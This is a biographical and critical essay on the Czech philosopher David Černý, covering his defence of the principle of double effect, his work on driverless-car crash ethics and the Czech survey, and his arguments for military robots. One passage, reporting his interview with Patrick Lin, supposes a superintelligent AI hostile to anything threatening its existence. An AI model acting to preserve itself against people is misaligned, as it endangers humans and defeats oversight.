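# David Černý: a Czech philosopher's path from bioethics to the ethics of robots and AI

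## Training in philosophy and early work in bioethics

David Černý (born 1977) is a Czech moral philosopher who works at two institutes of the Czech Academy of Sciences, the Institute of State and Law and the Institute of Computer Science. He shares his name with a well-known Czech sculptor. His early books dealt with abortion, stem cells, animals, and death and dying. He later turned to driverless cars, military robots and the risks of advanced AI. The most sustained work of his early period is a defence of the principle of double effect, an old rule about acts that do both good and harm.

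Černý studied philosophy in Bologna and Rome, and took a doctorate at the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas in Rome. He also has a Ph.D. from Charles University in Prague. According to the university's record of his thesis, *Princip dvojího účinku* (2015), he studied bioethics and defended the thesis at the First Faculty of Medicine on 21 December 2015. The Institute of State and Law names the same faculty on its staff page, *David Černý*, but the profile *David Černý* from the Karel Čapek Centre for Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST), a Prague research centre, calls the degree a Ph.D. in philosophy. The mix-up is understandable, because the thesis is a work of philosophy, with some 180 pages on Aquinas, later Catholic moralists and the trolley problem.

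He had joined the Institute of State and Law before that. Barakzihyová, Bartůněk and colleagues list him there, without a Ph.D. after his name, among the contributors to a volume written largely by physicians, and in 2013 the institute was already publishing books he had edited. The institute has work for an ethicist because it founded a unit for medical law and bioethics on 1 January 2011. In *Research Unit for Medical Law and Bioethics*, the institute describes the unit's task as comparative research on the legal and ethical problems of biology and medicine. The unit also publishes a journal, for which Černý has often written. Masaryk University's page *PhDr. David Černý, Ph.D.* also lists him as an assistant professor of medical ethics in Brno.

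### Books on the beginning and end of life

Černý produced most of his early books with lawyers from the same institute, and his 2015 thesis summary lists them. He wrote *Kmenové buňky* (Stem Cells, 2013), on the ethics and law of stem cell research, with Adam Doležal and Tomáš Doležal. He and Adam Doležal also edited a second volume on that subject, *Etické a právní aspekty výzkumu kmenových buněk* (Ethical and Legal Aspects of Stem Cell Research, 2013), and *Smrt a umírání* (Death and Dying, 2013). He wrote *Dobrý, nebo lepší život?* (A Good Life or a Better One?, 2015), on human enhancement, with Adam Doležal and Jan Payne, who supervised Černý's thesis. The Prague press Academia published his *Princip dvojího účinku. Zabíjení v mezích morálky* (The Principle of Double Effect: Killing within the Bounds of Morality) in 2016. CEVAST also credits him as author or co-author of monographs on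 the ethics of abortion and on animal rights.

His positions on life and death are conservative. In the thesis, *Princip dvojího účinku* (2015), he says the norm that matters most to him is that nobody may kill an innocent human being or wrongly interfere with that being's body or mind. He applies this norm before birth too. In his view, removing a foetus by suction is killing it, so he rejects the defence that a doctor who performs abortions could offer, that they only want to end unwanted pregnancies and have no wish to kill foetuses.

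In *Lidský život jako dobro* (Human Life as a Good), Černý (2018) tries to start from common ground by assuming that both sides of the euthanasia debate put the good life at the centre of ethics. He then criticises the two accounts of the good life that he finds among defenders of euthanasia: hedonism, which equates it with pleasure, and the theory that it consists in getting what one desires. He argues that both describe the good life badly and clash with common intuitions. Criticising them makes sense, because if pleasure and satisfied desire were all that made life good, a patient with neither would seem to have nothing left to lose. But many defenders of euthanasia rest their case on autonomy, the patient's right to decide, and they can give up both theories without changing their minds.

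Some of this disagreement comes from a more general one about what makes acts right. Consequentialism holds that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Deontological ethics, which Černý supports, holds that some duties and prohibitions apply even when breaking them would have better consequences. Hospitals and medical schools often use principlism, a less committal method that starts from a short list of principles, such as doing no harm, and weighs them when they conflict. For instance, when a patient refuses a life-saving transfusion, a doctor weighs respect for the patient's choice against the good the blood would do. Principlism lets people who disagree about what makes acts right discuss the same case. But its conclusions depend heavily on how the principles are weighed, whereas a deontologist like Černý thinks some acts are ruled out before any weighing begins.

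### Double effect at the bedside

Strict prohibitions are hard to uphold because decent people regularly do things they know will cause harm. The traditional solution is the principle of double effect, which says that an act with a good and a bad effect can be permissible if the harm is foreseen but not intended, is not the means to the good, and is not out of proportion to it. Černý adds a fourth condition, that the act itself must be acceptable. In *Princip dvojího účinku a trolleyologie*, Černý (2019) applies these conditions to a doctor who gives a dying patient opioids for pain, even though the drugs can depress breathing and so may shorten the patient's life.

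1. *The act itself must be good or at least morally neutral.* Giving an approved drug for its approved purpose meets this condition.
2. *The agent must intend only the good effect.* A doctor who adjusts the dose correctly is trying to relieve pain. They may foresee the death, given their expertise, but they do not aim at it.
3. *The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.* The drug relieves the pain. The patient's death contributes nothing to the relief.
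4. *The good effect must outweigh the bad one.* If the pain is severe and chronic, relief outweighs the risk of an earlier death.

The second condition seems open to abuse, since a doctor could kill a patient and call it pain relief. In the thesis, Černý considers a hard case in which two doctors inject the same opioid in the same dose and both expect the patient to die. One has been raising the dose step by step because nothing weaker worked. The other is carrying out euthanasia at the patient's request. Černý separates them by what each would do next. If the patient survives and sleeps peacefully, the first doctor has succeeded and stops, while the second has failed and has to inject again. If another drug could make the opioid less lethal, the first doctor would add it and the second would not.

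So Černý holds that an intention shows up in a pattern of conduct, including what a person would do if it became necessary. He takes the idea from the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of plans. In Bratman's account, intentions commit people to seeing an act through, lead them to form further intentions about means, and rule out conflicting intentions.

Černý concludes that only the second of the two doctors uses death as a means. This does not show that euthanasia is wrong, and he grants that a supporter of double effect could accept it. Condemning euthanasia also requires the premise that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong, even at that person's request.

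### The Routledge book

The 2016 book became *The Principle of Double Effect: A History and Philosophical Defense*, which Routledge published in English. CEVAST dates it to 2022, while the Young Academy of Europe gives both 2020 and 2022. The dates differ because the book was first published in 2020, according to the Czech Academy's library catalogue, and first appeared in paperback in 2022, according to a German library record. The chapters Routledge lists match those of the thesis, where readers can follow the argument in detail.

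Much of this work is historical. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided they intend to save their own life and use no more force than this requires. Černý sees this as the first version of double effect, disagreeing with writers who trace it to the theologians of Salamanca. *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also credits Aquinas.

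Černý also thinks it is a mistake to speak of *the* principle of double effect, because authors have meant different things by it. The nineteenth-century Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury gave it roughly its modern form, with several separate conditions. The German Jesuit Peter Knauer later reduced these to one: a person may allow a bad effect if they have a proportionate reason. For Knauer, a harm with such a reason does not count as intended in the moral sense, so intention plays no independent role. In the American theologian Garth Hallett's version, the principle becomes a rule for maximising value. That is very close to what a deontologist wanted to avoid, which helps explain why Černý keeps the longer list of conditions.

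Černý argues that if intentions matter to the morality of acts, the principle is reasonable. He does not claim to refute consequentialism. Some philosophers deny that intentions matter in this way, and he discusses one of them, the American James Rachels, at length. In Rachels's example, two grandchildren visit their grandmother in hospital and cheer her up equally. One loves her and the other wants to inherit. Rachels says that they did the same thing, so if one acted rightly, both did. In his view, we can use their motives only to judge who has the better character.

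Černý replies that Rachels has assumed what he needed to prove, namely that an act is nothing more than the change it makes in the world. Two people might each drink a glass of poison and die, one thinking it was water and the other wanting to die. Their movements and the results are identical, but one death is an accident and the other a suicide. Černý therefore distinguishes a characterising intention, which fixes what kind of act someone performs, from a final intention, which is the reason they perform it. On this account, the greedy grandchild's visit is also an attempt at manipulation.

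This shows that we need intentions to *describe* what people do. It less clearly shows that intentions make acts right or wrong. Rachels could accept the point about the poison and still say that the difference between manipulation and affection matters only to how we judge the grandchildren, and that the visit was right in both cases.

### The problem of closeness

A more serious objection comes from people who accept that intentions matter. Catholic moralists traditionally allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the foetus will die. They forbid craniotomy, in which a doctor crushes the skull of a foetus during an obstructed birth to save the mother. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no moral difference. He argued that the doctor performing a craniotomy need not intend the death either, since the doctor only needs to get the foetus out.

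The British philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the problem with a party of cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. The water is rising, and they have dynamite. They might claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought the two events were too close for one to be intended and the other merely foreseen. Everyone agrees that the excuse is absurd, but defenders of double effect need a principled reason for rejecting it. Without one, almost any killing could count as a side effect if it were described cleverly enough.

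Asking what the agent would do next does not obviously help. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci considers a bomber who attacks a school to terrify the enemy and claims to need only that the children *look* dead. He will choose his bombs carefully and fly back if the first raid fails, just as someone who intends to kill would. But the aim of making the children look dead explains this behaviour equally well.

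Černý has two answers. In one, he grants for the sake of argument that the doctor does not intend the death. But the doctor certainly intends to crush the skull, and the health of the foetus gives no reason to do so. Crushing it is therefore mutilation, unlike the amputation of a gangrenous leg with the patient's consent, which is treatment. Černý counts mutilation as wrong in itself, so the craniotomy fails the first condition whether or not the doctor intends the death. Černý says the same of the cavers and the bomber.

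Černý prefers to answer that people cannot simply choose which intentions their acts have. A thief who takes a neighbour's watch intends theft, even if the word never crosses his mind. A student who raises her hand in a lecture and, when called on, explains that she just wanted her hand in the air is not making sense. We ascribe intentions on the assumption that people are rational and understand what they are doing, and an obstetrician understands what crushing a skull is. Černý concludes that closeness is a pseudo-problem that arises from an overly subjective picture of intention.

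That seems too quick. The argument from mutilation works only for those who share his list of acts that are wrong in themselves, and it makes intention matter much less. The preferred answer creates a problem in palliative care, because the palliative doctor is also an expert and, in the hard version of the case, knows that the dose will kill. If knowledge is enough to attribute an intention to kill to the obstetrician, it seems enough to attribute one to the palliative doctor.

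Černý would reply that crushing a skull *is* killing, whereas some other acts only lead to death. His example is a captain who shuts the watertight doors of a sinking ship with sailors still below. If the sailors had got out in time, nobody would have died, so shutting the doors was not itself a killing. But a patient might also survive a huge dose of opioids, and a man might survive being pushed off a bridge to stop a runaway tram, yet Černý ascribes an intention to kill only to the person who pushes, not to the doctor who injects. Asking what each would do next does not help either, because the person on the bridge has no reason to kill the man once the tram has stopped. Perhaps a line between constituting a death and causing one sorts all these cases correctly, but his examples do not settle where it runs.

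His reply to Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, is stronger. Singer objects that the fourth condition is covertly consequentialist, since it requires people to compare good and bad effects. Černý points out that the comparison starts only after the other conditions have excluded some acts altogether, and that it involves more than counting. For example, a harm that would have happened anyway needs less justification than a new one, and an agent who can reach the same goal with less harm must do so. Prior duties also matter. In another of his shipwreck examples, the captain can close a door that traps five sailors or one that traps three passengers. Saving the sailors would save more lives, but Černý's captain saves the passengers because he and his crew had accepted a duty to protect them, along with the risks that came with it.

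## From medical ethics to driverless cars, 2018 to 2022

Černý's work on double effect already included the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. A runaway tram is about to kill five workers, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people say they would divert it. In a later variant, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge in front of it, and most people say they would not, although the numbers are the same. Double effect gives a reason for the difference. The death of the worker on the side track does nothing to save the five, whereas the man from the bridge saves them by being hit. For a driverless car, someone has to settle such questions before it leaves the factory.

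From May to December 2017, the year after Černý's Czech book on double effect, Czech researchers ran an online survey on autonomous vehicles, which can drive themselves. The survey opened with nine trolley-style pictures, and Černý co-wrote the paper on the results. The timing suggests that he came to the subject through this work.

A year later, on 12 October 2018, the directors of the Czech Academy's institutes of philosophy, law and computer science founded the Karel Čapek Centre (CEVAST) with the dean of the Faculty of Science at Charles University, according to *Etika pro budoucnost* (Ethics for the Future), an article in the Academy's magazine (Černoch and Matušková, 2018). The article lists Černý among the centre's "founding fathers", along with the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann and the philosopher Tomáš Hříbek. The founders named it after the writer whose 1920 play *R.U.R.* made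 the word "robot" famous, though they said they did not share Čapek's scepticism about technology. They planned to study driverless cars, military systems and robotic carers, but also genetic modification and stem cells, so Černý could continue working on bioethics.

Around this time he interviewed Patrick Lin, an American philosopher of technology who had agreed to join the Centre. In *An Interview with Prof. Patrick Lin*, Černý says that thinking machines already outperform people in some domains, and that many researchers expect general AI, a system that can solve the same range of cognitive problems as a human, relatively soon. Superintelligence, which would exceed human ability in every respect, might then be "just one more step" away. He cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and adds that such a system could be unpredictable, and even hostile to anything that threatened its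 existence, including people. Although he was asking questions and mostly reporting what others believed, he was taking the danger seriously years before he argued about it in public.

Lin declined to make predictions and said that the most important step is always the next one. Černý asked whether disagreement between utilitarians and deontologists would hold up the design of ethical machines, and Lin thought it would not. He recommended examining a question with several ethical theories, as a careful computer user runs several malware scanners because each misses something. In his view, a genuine dilemma has no agreed answer, so a carmaker should be able to show that it thought the problem through before selling the car.

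### Reacting and deciding

Černoch and Matušková open their article with a crash. An older woman steps into the road without noticing an approaching car, while a small child breaks away from a parent and runs towards her from the other side. If the car brakes and keeps straight, it hits both, but if it swerves, it hits only one. A human driver would probably jerk the wheel away from whichever person they saw first, and would not be to blame for killing the other. Software has no instincts and does not panic, and it can compare the options. Černý concludes that we can judge an autonomous car's conduct morally precisely because it decides rather than reacting as a person does.

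The car "decides" only in a loose sense, since it applies a rule that people gave it. This arguably makes the argument stronger, because we can certainly judge the programmers who chose the rule, whatever we think of the car. They have months to make the choice, while a driver has a fraction of a second. They can also ask for advice, and they know that their choice will govern every car with the same software.

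Most people would save the child, who has more of life to lose, rather than the older woman. Černý pointed out that cars programmed to do the same would systematically discriminate by age. He saw arguments for and against sacrificing the older woman, and admitted that ethicists did not yet know what to do.

Double effect helps more in simpler cases. If a car swerves away from two pedestrians and hits one, the death of the one does not help to save the two, just as in the side-track case. But with the woman and the child, swerving either way seems to meet the first three of Černý's conditions. Only the fourth, which compares the good effect with the bad, could distinguish the two manoeuvres, and age enters into that comparison.

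### The Centre's rules for AI

The Centre soon took up the wider question of which ethics should govern AI. It did so in *Etická pravidla regulace AI* (Ethical Rules for Regulating AI), a paper from between December 2018 and June 2019 that names no individual author. It compares consequentialism with deontological ethics, and illustrates the former with a car that minimises harm. When a collision threatens, the car goes through five steps:

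1. It lists the possible manoeuvres, such as turning left, turning right, carrying on, or braking hard without steering.
2. It predicts the consequences of each.
3. It works out the total harm that each would be expected to cause.
4. It identifies the manoeuvre with the lowest total.
5. It carries out that manoeuvre.

The third step raises most of the ethical questions. The Centre distinguishes harm to property, health and life, and the car needs a way to compare harms within and between these categories. Suppose that swerving one way would certainly kill the woman and swerving the other would certainly kill the child. Each option causes one death, so the car cannot choose between them unless its programmers have already decided whether a child's death is worse.

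The Centre does see an attraction in consequentialism, because its single rule cannot conflict with other rules. It contrasts this with a medical robot that must minimise suffering, respect patients' wishes and never kill. If a patient in untreatable pain keeps asking to die, the robot cannot obey all three rules.

Even so, the Centre finds consequentialism unsuitable as a general basis for regulating AI. People disagree about whether the benefit to maximise is happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, and it is unclear how a machine would measure any of these. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a deontological rule that tells AI to do good also needs an account of what is good. The moral difference between the two approaches is clearer in the Centre's other example of a medical robot, which could save five dying patients by taking a healthy person's organs. A robot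 that maximised benefit would take them, but one that followed a strict rule against murder would not.

The Centre proposes five principles in place of consequentialism: AI should do good (beneficence), do no harm (non-maleficence), respect people's autonomy, be fair, and be transparent. The first four come from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised them in a 1979 textbook, with fairness under the name of justice. The Centre's example of fairness is also medical. A hospital with only one surgical robot cannot offer it to every patient, but must consider all of them fairly. The Centre describes the fifth principle, transparency, as specific to AI. It means that people should be able to check AI systems and understand at least roughly how they work.

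None of these principles determines whom a car should hit when every option hurts someone. The Centre accepts this and expects that crash decisions will need both deontological requirements and consequentialist reasoning, but it does not explain how to combine them. One natural way would be to use the principles to rule out some manoeuvres and then choose the least harmful of the rest, as Černý's version of double effect does.

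### A Czech survey on who should be saved

The 2017 survey tested what people want from driverless cars. *How virtue signalling makes us better* (Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 2,769 volunteers, 88% of them Czech. After the nine pictures, the participants read about three types of car. The "Tank" always protects its passengers. The "Calculator" saves as many lives as possible, even at its passengers' expense. The "Knight" will not change direction if doing so would kill someone, even to save more people. The paper calls these the selfish, altruistic and conservative cars, respectively.

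The participants then chose a car for themselves, first assuming that nobody would find out and then assuming that everyone could see the type at a glance. They also chose one secretly for a beloved child. Finally, they imagined voting in parliament, in secret and in public, on which type should be the only legal one.

| Choice | Selfish | Altruistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, secret | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
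| Own car, visible | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| Child's car, secret | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Parliament, secret vote | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| Parliament, public vote | 17.1% | 69.9% | 13.0% |

People were much more altruistic when choosing for society than for their children. Whether others could see the choice also mattered, at least when people chose their own cars. Of those who chose the altruistic car in public, 24% had chosen the selfish one in secret.

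Kopecky and colleagues therefore recommend that the state decide which type to allow. If it leaves the choice to buyers, they want the law to require a visible mark, such as a colour or stripes, so that owners of selfish cars have to face their neighbours. They also want the law to make it hard to put an altruistic mark on a selfish car. They oppose taxing selfish cars more heavily, because the rich could then buy their way to safety.

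The evidence for this is weaker than the sample size suggests. The volunteers came from the researchers' own website and Facebook page, and more than half held a degree or were studying for one. Everyone filled in an anonymous questionnaire, so nobody's choice was actually public. All five questions were also on one page, so participants could easily see that the researchers were comparing secret choices with visible ones and guess the expected result. Kopecky and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not representative and that they measured what people say, not what they do. The two can differ a lot. Černoch and Matušková describe a staged experiment from a 2017 documentary in which people believed they could really divert a train. Only two out of seven did, although about 90% say in questionnaires that they would. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the gap is a reason to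 be cautious about the stripes.

The paper may also surprise readers of Černý's earlier work, because he and his co-authors call the altruistic algorithm the right choice, "especially" on consequentialist grounds, and say that deontology is at least compatible with it. The two are compatible in many crashes, because swerving towards fewer people can satisfy the principle of double effect. But a car that always minimised deaths would also ram an occupied car into the path of a runaway lorry if this saved more people. That looks much more like pushing the man off the bridge, and Černý's principle would presumably forbid it.

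### The ministry's ethics commission

The Centre had complained in its paper on rules for AI that the Czech Republic had no expert commission on the subject. In March 2020 the Ministry of Transport set up an advisory commission on connected and autonomous vehicles, which Černý chaired. Its thirteen members included Hříbek, Wiedermann, the lawyers Adam and Tomáš Doležal, who had written with Černý on stem cells, and engineers from Škoda Auto and the testing company TÜV SÜD.

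In May 2021 the commission published *Etická doporučení pro provoz propojených a autonomních vozidel* (Ethical Recommendations for the Operation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles), with six ethical, six legal and nine technical recommendations. It based them on principlism. *Annex 1 to the Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021), the ministry's English version, says principlism arose from "dissatisfaction with the state of medical ethics". The commission kept the four principles of medical ethics (non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy and justice) and added dignity, inclusiveness and responsibility, for a total of seven. Transparency, previously listed as a principle, became part of the recommendations.

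The commission defines non-maleficence as a ban on *intentionally* causing harm. This matters for crashes, because a ban on all harm would be useless to a car that cannot avoid hitting someone. The commission's wording also leaves room for double effect's distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, though the commission does not draw that connection.

The six ethical recommendations are mostly about other things:

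- **Mobility as a whole.** The state should plan for driverless cars as one part of transport and city life. The commission suggests starting with farming and freight, where the benefits are large and the disruption small. It also worries that carmakers might lobby for a ban on cycling because software finds cyclists hard to predict.
- **Ethical monitoring.** Researchers should survey public attitudes and moral intuitions at least once a year, and repeat the Czech research on intuitions about crashes at least every three years.
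- **Public health.** Driverless cars should make roads safer still, and an independent body, not the manufacturers, should collect the basic data.
- **Data.** Companies should handle data transparently, fairly and securely. For instance, a car that avoids districts with a bad reputation could deepen social divisions.
- **The environment.** The overall effect should be positive. The commission doubts that this will happen by itself, because cheap shared cars could draw passengers away from public transport.
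- **A culture of responsibility.** Developers and managers should take courses in ethics and accept responsibility in advance, instead of waiting for someone to assign blame after an accident.

The commission is cautious about crashes. It considers it important to ask whether a car should spare a pensioner or a mother with a pram, but expects only more general principles to last. It says such dilemmas usually have no clearly acceptable solution. It recommends looking for one that society can live with through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their theories and intuitions to each other until they fit. The commission regards intuitions alone as "mere data" because first reactions to a new technology may change with experience.

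The commission's legal recommendations are firmer. It says the state should allow driverless cars only if they will clearly cause less harm overall than human drivers, and that human life and health must always count for more than property. Under the second rule, a car should hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, but neither rule covers which pedestrian to hit. The commission also foresees cars set to sacrifice their passengers for the safety of others, which would create a new problem for insurers because the car would not have malfunctioned. It asks whether other road users should have a right to know about such settings.

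Kopecky and colleagues report that a German commission had gone further in 2017, prohibiting cars from offsetting victims against one another, although it thought reducing the number of injuries might be justifiable. They take this position to imply the conservative car, which was the least popular in every Czech scenario. Černý and the philosopher Daniel Novotný, who both co-wrote the survey, were members of the Czech commission, which endorsed neither the German prohibition nor the altruistic car.

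Czech road law at the time required drivers to give driving their full attention, so the commission called for revising it to cover cars that need less attention or no driver at all. It saw less need to change civil liability, because Czech law already made a vehicle's operator liable for damage regardless of fault. The commission thought this rule, together with compulsory insurance, would work for driverless cars too.

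### The Oxford volume and the trolley objection

In 2022 Oxford University Press published *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: The Trolley Problem and Beyond*, which Černý edited with Hříbek and the American philosopher Ryan Jenkins. In *Autonomous vehicles* (2022), the Czech Academy of Sciences calls the book the first complete monograph on the subject, though it is a collection by many authors. In the book, Hříbek argues that driverless cars could help restore the traditional city for pedestrians. Novotný and the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom observe that people drive very differently in Thailand and the Czech Republic. They doubt that one set of explicit rules could serve both countries, and suggest that cars should learn in the driving schools of each culture.

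In his own chapter, Černý returns to whether a car should consider the age of its victims, a question he could not answer in 2018. He now says that, under clearly defined conditions, distinguishing by age need not be discrimination. This change of emphasis is plausible, since hospitals sometimes consider how many years a patient stands to gain from a scarce treatment without regarding older patients as worth less. But the car would be using age to choose whom to hit, rather than to distribute a benefit.

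When the editors launched the book in Prague that December, the Academy announced a successor to the Karel Čapek Centre. The new Centre for Environmental and Technology Ethics would continue this work from January 2023 and extend it to climate change, according to the Academy's press release for the launch, *Cestování budoucnosti od teorie k praxi* (The Travel of the Future from Theory to Practice, 2022).

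Many engineers would say that the trolley problem tells them little, and some of Černý's colleagues have said something similar. In 2018 Wiedermann called the choice between the woman and the child an interesting but "artificial" problem, because statistics show that such accidents are extremely rare. The thought experiment also assumes that the tram will kill everyone on the track, whereas a real car has only uncertain information about who is in front of it and what will happen if it swerves. Kopecký and Jirout Košová, two of Černý's co-authors on the survey, argue that trolley cases are not the most serious obstacle to public acceptance. They think that ordinary drivers' willingness to hand over control and the absence of a moral agent behind the wheel may matter more.

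Černý replies that the thought experiment shows what people expect of machines in an emergency, and helps to analyse how harm should be distributed and to map the situations in which it can occur. The survey paper adds a commercial reason, since buyers will want sensible answers about collisions, however rare collisions turn out to be.

These replies justify studying trolley cases, but they do not give an engineer much to program. A more useful case appears almost in passing in Černoch and Matušková's article. A driverless car is being overtaken by two motorcyclists, one on each side, and only one is wearing a helmet. The road narrows, and the car has to move closer to one of them. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive a collision, but moving towards that rider penalises the person who obeyed the law. The question arises even if nobody dies, because the room the car leaves on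 each side affects how risk is distributed. Trolley cases can show that fairness matters here as well as the expected number of deaths. But an engineer cannot use them, or a survey about cases where death is certain, to work out how many centimetres of difference a helmet should make.

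## The case for military robots, from 2021

In May 2021, the same month his commission published its recommendations on driverless cars, Černý gave a lecture on just war and military robots. In October 2019 his colleagues at the Karel Čapek Centre had invited Daniel Statman, an Israeli specialist in just war theory, to speak on drones. Carmakers and armies both have to decide in advance how a machine will treat people it might kill, though only an armed robot may kill while working as intended.

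Many researchers want no lethal autonomous robots. Rychlík (2018) reported in *Nezabiješ 2.0* (Thou Shalt Not Kill 2.0) on a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation. Its signatories, some of them Czech, held that people must never leave killing to a machine. Černý, however, finds good reasons to use such robots and calls a complete ban unrealistic in a short paper, *Etika letálních autonomních vojenských robotů* (The Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Military Robots, 2023).

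Černý wants armies to use military robots in line with just war theory, the moral principles on when a war may be started and how it may be fought. The principles on starting a war, *jus ad bellum*, include having a just cause and fighting only as a last resort. Velek (2024), in *Spravedlivá válka* (The Just War), counts six of them and notes that they grew out of wars between sovereign states. The principles on fighting, *jus in bello*, require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Double effect is relevant here because it distinguishes a pilot who bombs an arms factory, foreseeing that people living next door will die, from one who bombs their homes to terrify the enemy and so uses their deaths as a means.

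### What makes a robot autonomous

Černý defines a military robot as a kind of agent, a system that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on the world through actuators, such as motors. The robot must exist in the physical world, turn what it perceives into plans, carry out the plan it selects, be autonomous in at least part of its operation, and serve military goals. A drone therefore counts as a robot only during the parts of its mission that it flies independently. The paper is mainly about lethal autonomous military robots, which can select and attack a target without human intervention.

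To say what "autonomous" means, Černý borrows a scheme from the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburini. It treats autonomy as a relation between four things, written ⟨S, t, S\*, e⟩. Černý's example is the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung developed for the border between North and South Korea:

- *S* is the system itself, here the sentry robot.
- *t* is its task, which is to guard the border and stop intruders.
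- *S\** is whatever other system *S* may depend on, such as a human operator or another AI.
- *e* is the environment, a strip of land that nobody may enter.

In fully autonomous mode, the robot identifies a target, decides to shoot and shoots without any *S\** intervening. Černý thinks this could work on a closed border, because anything the robot recognises as human there may be a target. Elsewhere, the same robot might be unable to tell legitimate targets from other people, and a human would have to approve its actions. So we can't say whether a robot is autonomous without saying what it is doing and where. This is useful for regulation because a state could allow full autonomy in one place and forbid it in another.

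The border case is harder than Černý makes it sound. Someone in the forbidden strip might be a defector, a lost farmer or a soldier with his hands up, so a robot that recognises a human being has not necessarily recognised a legitimate target. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who supports such robots, listed the recognition of surrendered or wounded enemies among the open research problems.

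### Fewer casualties and no revenge

Černý's main argument for military robots is that if they replace soldiers, fewer soldiers will die, lose limbs, develop post-traumatic stress disorder or kill themselves. He also mentions lower costs and fuel consumption, but gives them less weight.

Enemy soldiers might also benefit. Winning a just war does not require killing them, so a precise robot could aim to wound. Černý grants that the wounds would have to be fairly serious, or the soldiers would return to the fight once they recovered. The idea resembles Aquinas's view that people defending themselves may use no more force than they need.

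Černý spends most time on protecting civilians. Soldiers may want revenge for dead friends, or dehumanise the enemy by constantly using insulting names. Some lack training or experience, some sink into depression and frustration, and some enjoy killing. A robot has no such feelings, so he expects fewer murders, rapes and acts of torture.

His list of causes closely matches part of a longer list in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin also includes unclear orders, high turnover among commanders, an enemy who is hard to identify, and pressure to produce a high body count. Černý omits these causes, which robots would do least to remove. A commander under pressure for a high body count can give a robot a loose definition of a target, and the robot will not feel uneasy about applying it.

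Soldiers' feelings also sometimes prevent killing. Arkin cites interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have disputed the 15% figure, but some soldiers do hold their fire out of pity or disgust. Arkin would partly make up for the loss of this restraint by designing robots that can refuse an unethical order, but Černý's paper has no such proposal.

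### The survey from Iraq

To show how badly soldiers can behave, Černý cites a survey of American troops in Iraq. He takes the figures from a 2015 book by Jai Galliott. They go back to the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), for which researchers collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between late August and early October 2006. Arkin quotes the findings directly from that report, and Černý's six match his:

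- About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily.
- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.
- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or to obtain important information.
- 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents.
- Asked whether their superiors had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians, a third of marines and more than one soldier in four did not agree.
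- 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite training in ethics.

Černý calls the results alarming, but the army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, was more reassuring. She said that anger was normal in people who had seen friends killed, and that good leadership had kept the troops from acting on it (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Her claim about leadership is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated someone or something, although this broad category ranged from theft and needless damage to hitting and kicking.

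One result that Černý does not mention supports his case. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. This is only a correlation. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) cautions against a similar inference about mental health, suggesting it is more likely that some troops did things in combat and felt guilty or depressed afterwards. But it is easy to believe that anger makes soldiers treat civilians worse.

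These findings may not be a reason to use robots. The Pentagon responded with more training, and the Marine Corps raised recruits' instruction in core values from 14 to 41.5 hours. The survey shows that people fall short of the rules, but it contains no information about robots, and nobody had measured how often a robot would shoot the wrong person in the same streets. Iraq was also a bad place to start, because the troops there were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. In his 2014 slides, Arkin would restrict lethal robots to specialised missions in wars between states, explicitly exclude counterinsurgency, and send robots alongside soldiers rather than in their place. Černý writes of robots gradually replacing human combatants, and supports this with evidence from the kind of war that Arkin excludes.

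One of Arkin's arguments seems to me stronger than the one from emotion because it would hold even if soldiers were perfectly calm.

When it is unclear whether an approaching man is armed, a soldier has to think of his own life, but a robot can wait to find out, because the army loses only a machine if waiting turns out to be a mistake.

Even a patient robot needs instructions about how much harm to civilians is too much. In his Prague lecture, Statman described a study in which experts on the ethics and law of war often could not say how many civilian casualties a military target would justify. Those who did answer disagreed widely. A programmer could make every robot apply the same threshold, but experts don't agree on what it should be.

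### Risks to manage, or reasons for a ban

Černý considers several ways the promised benefits could turn into harms. Neural networks depend on their training data, so gaps in the data could lead a robot to mistake a civilian for a combatant or a friendly soldier for an enemy. An enemy could also tamper with the robot's visual input. Černý cites research in which changing a single pixel made a network classify a dog as a cat. Worse, hackers could take control of robots among friendly troops, or terrorists could use them against civilians to spread panic.

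He replies that these are risks rather than negative factors, and that every modern technology has risks. Someone could hack a driverless car and use it to kill, but he thinks the benefits of driverless transport are greater. He adds that knowing about a risk helps people prevent it. If poor data cause misidentification, he thinks the right response is to set conditions for training and using the robots.

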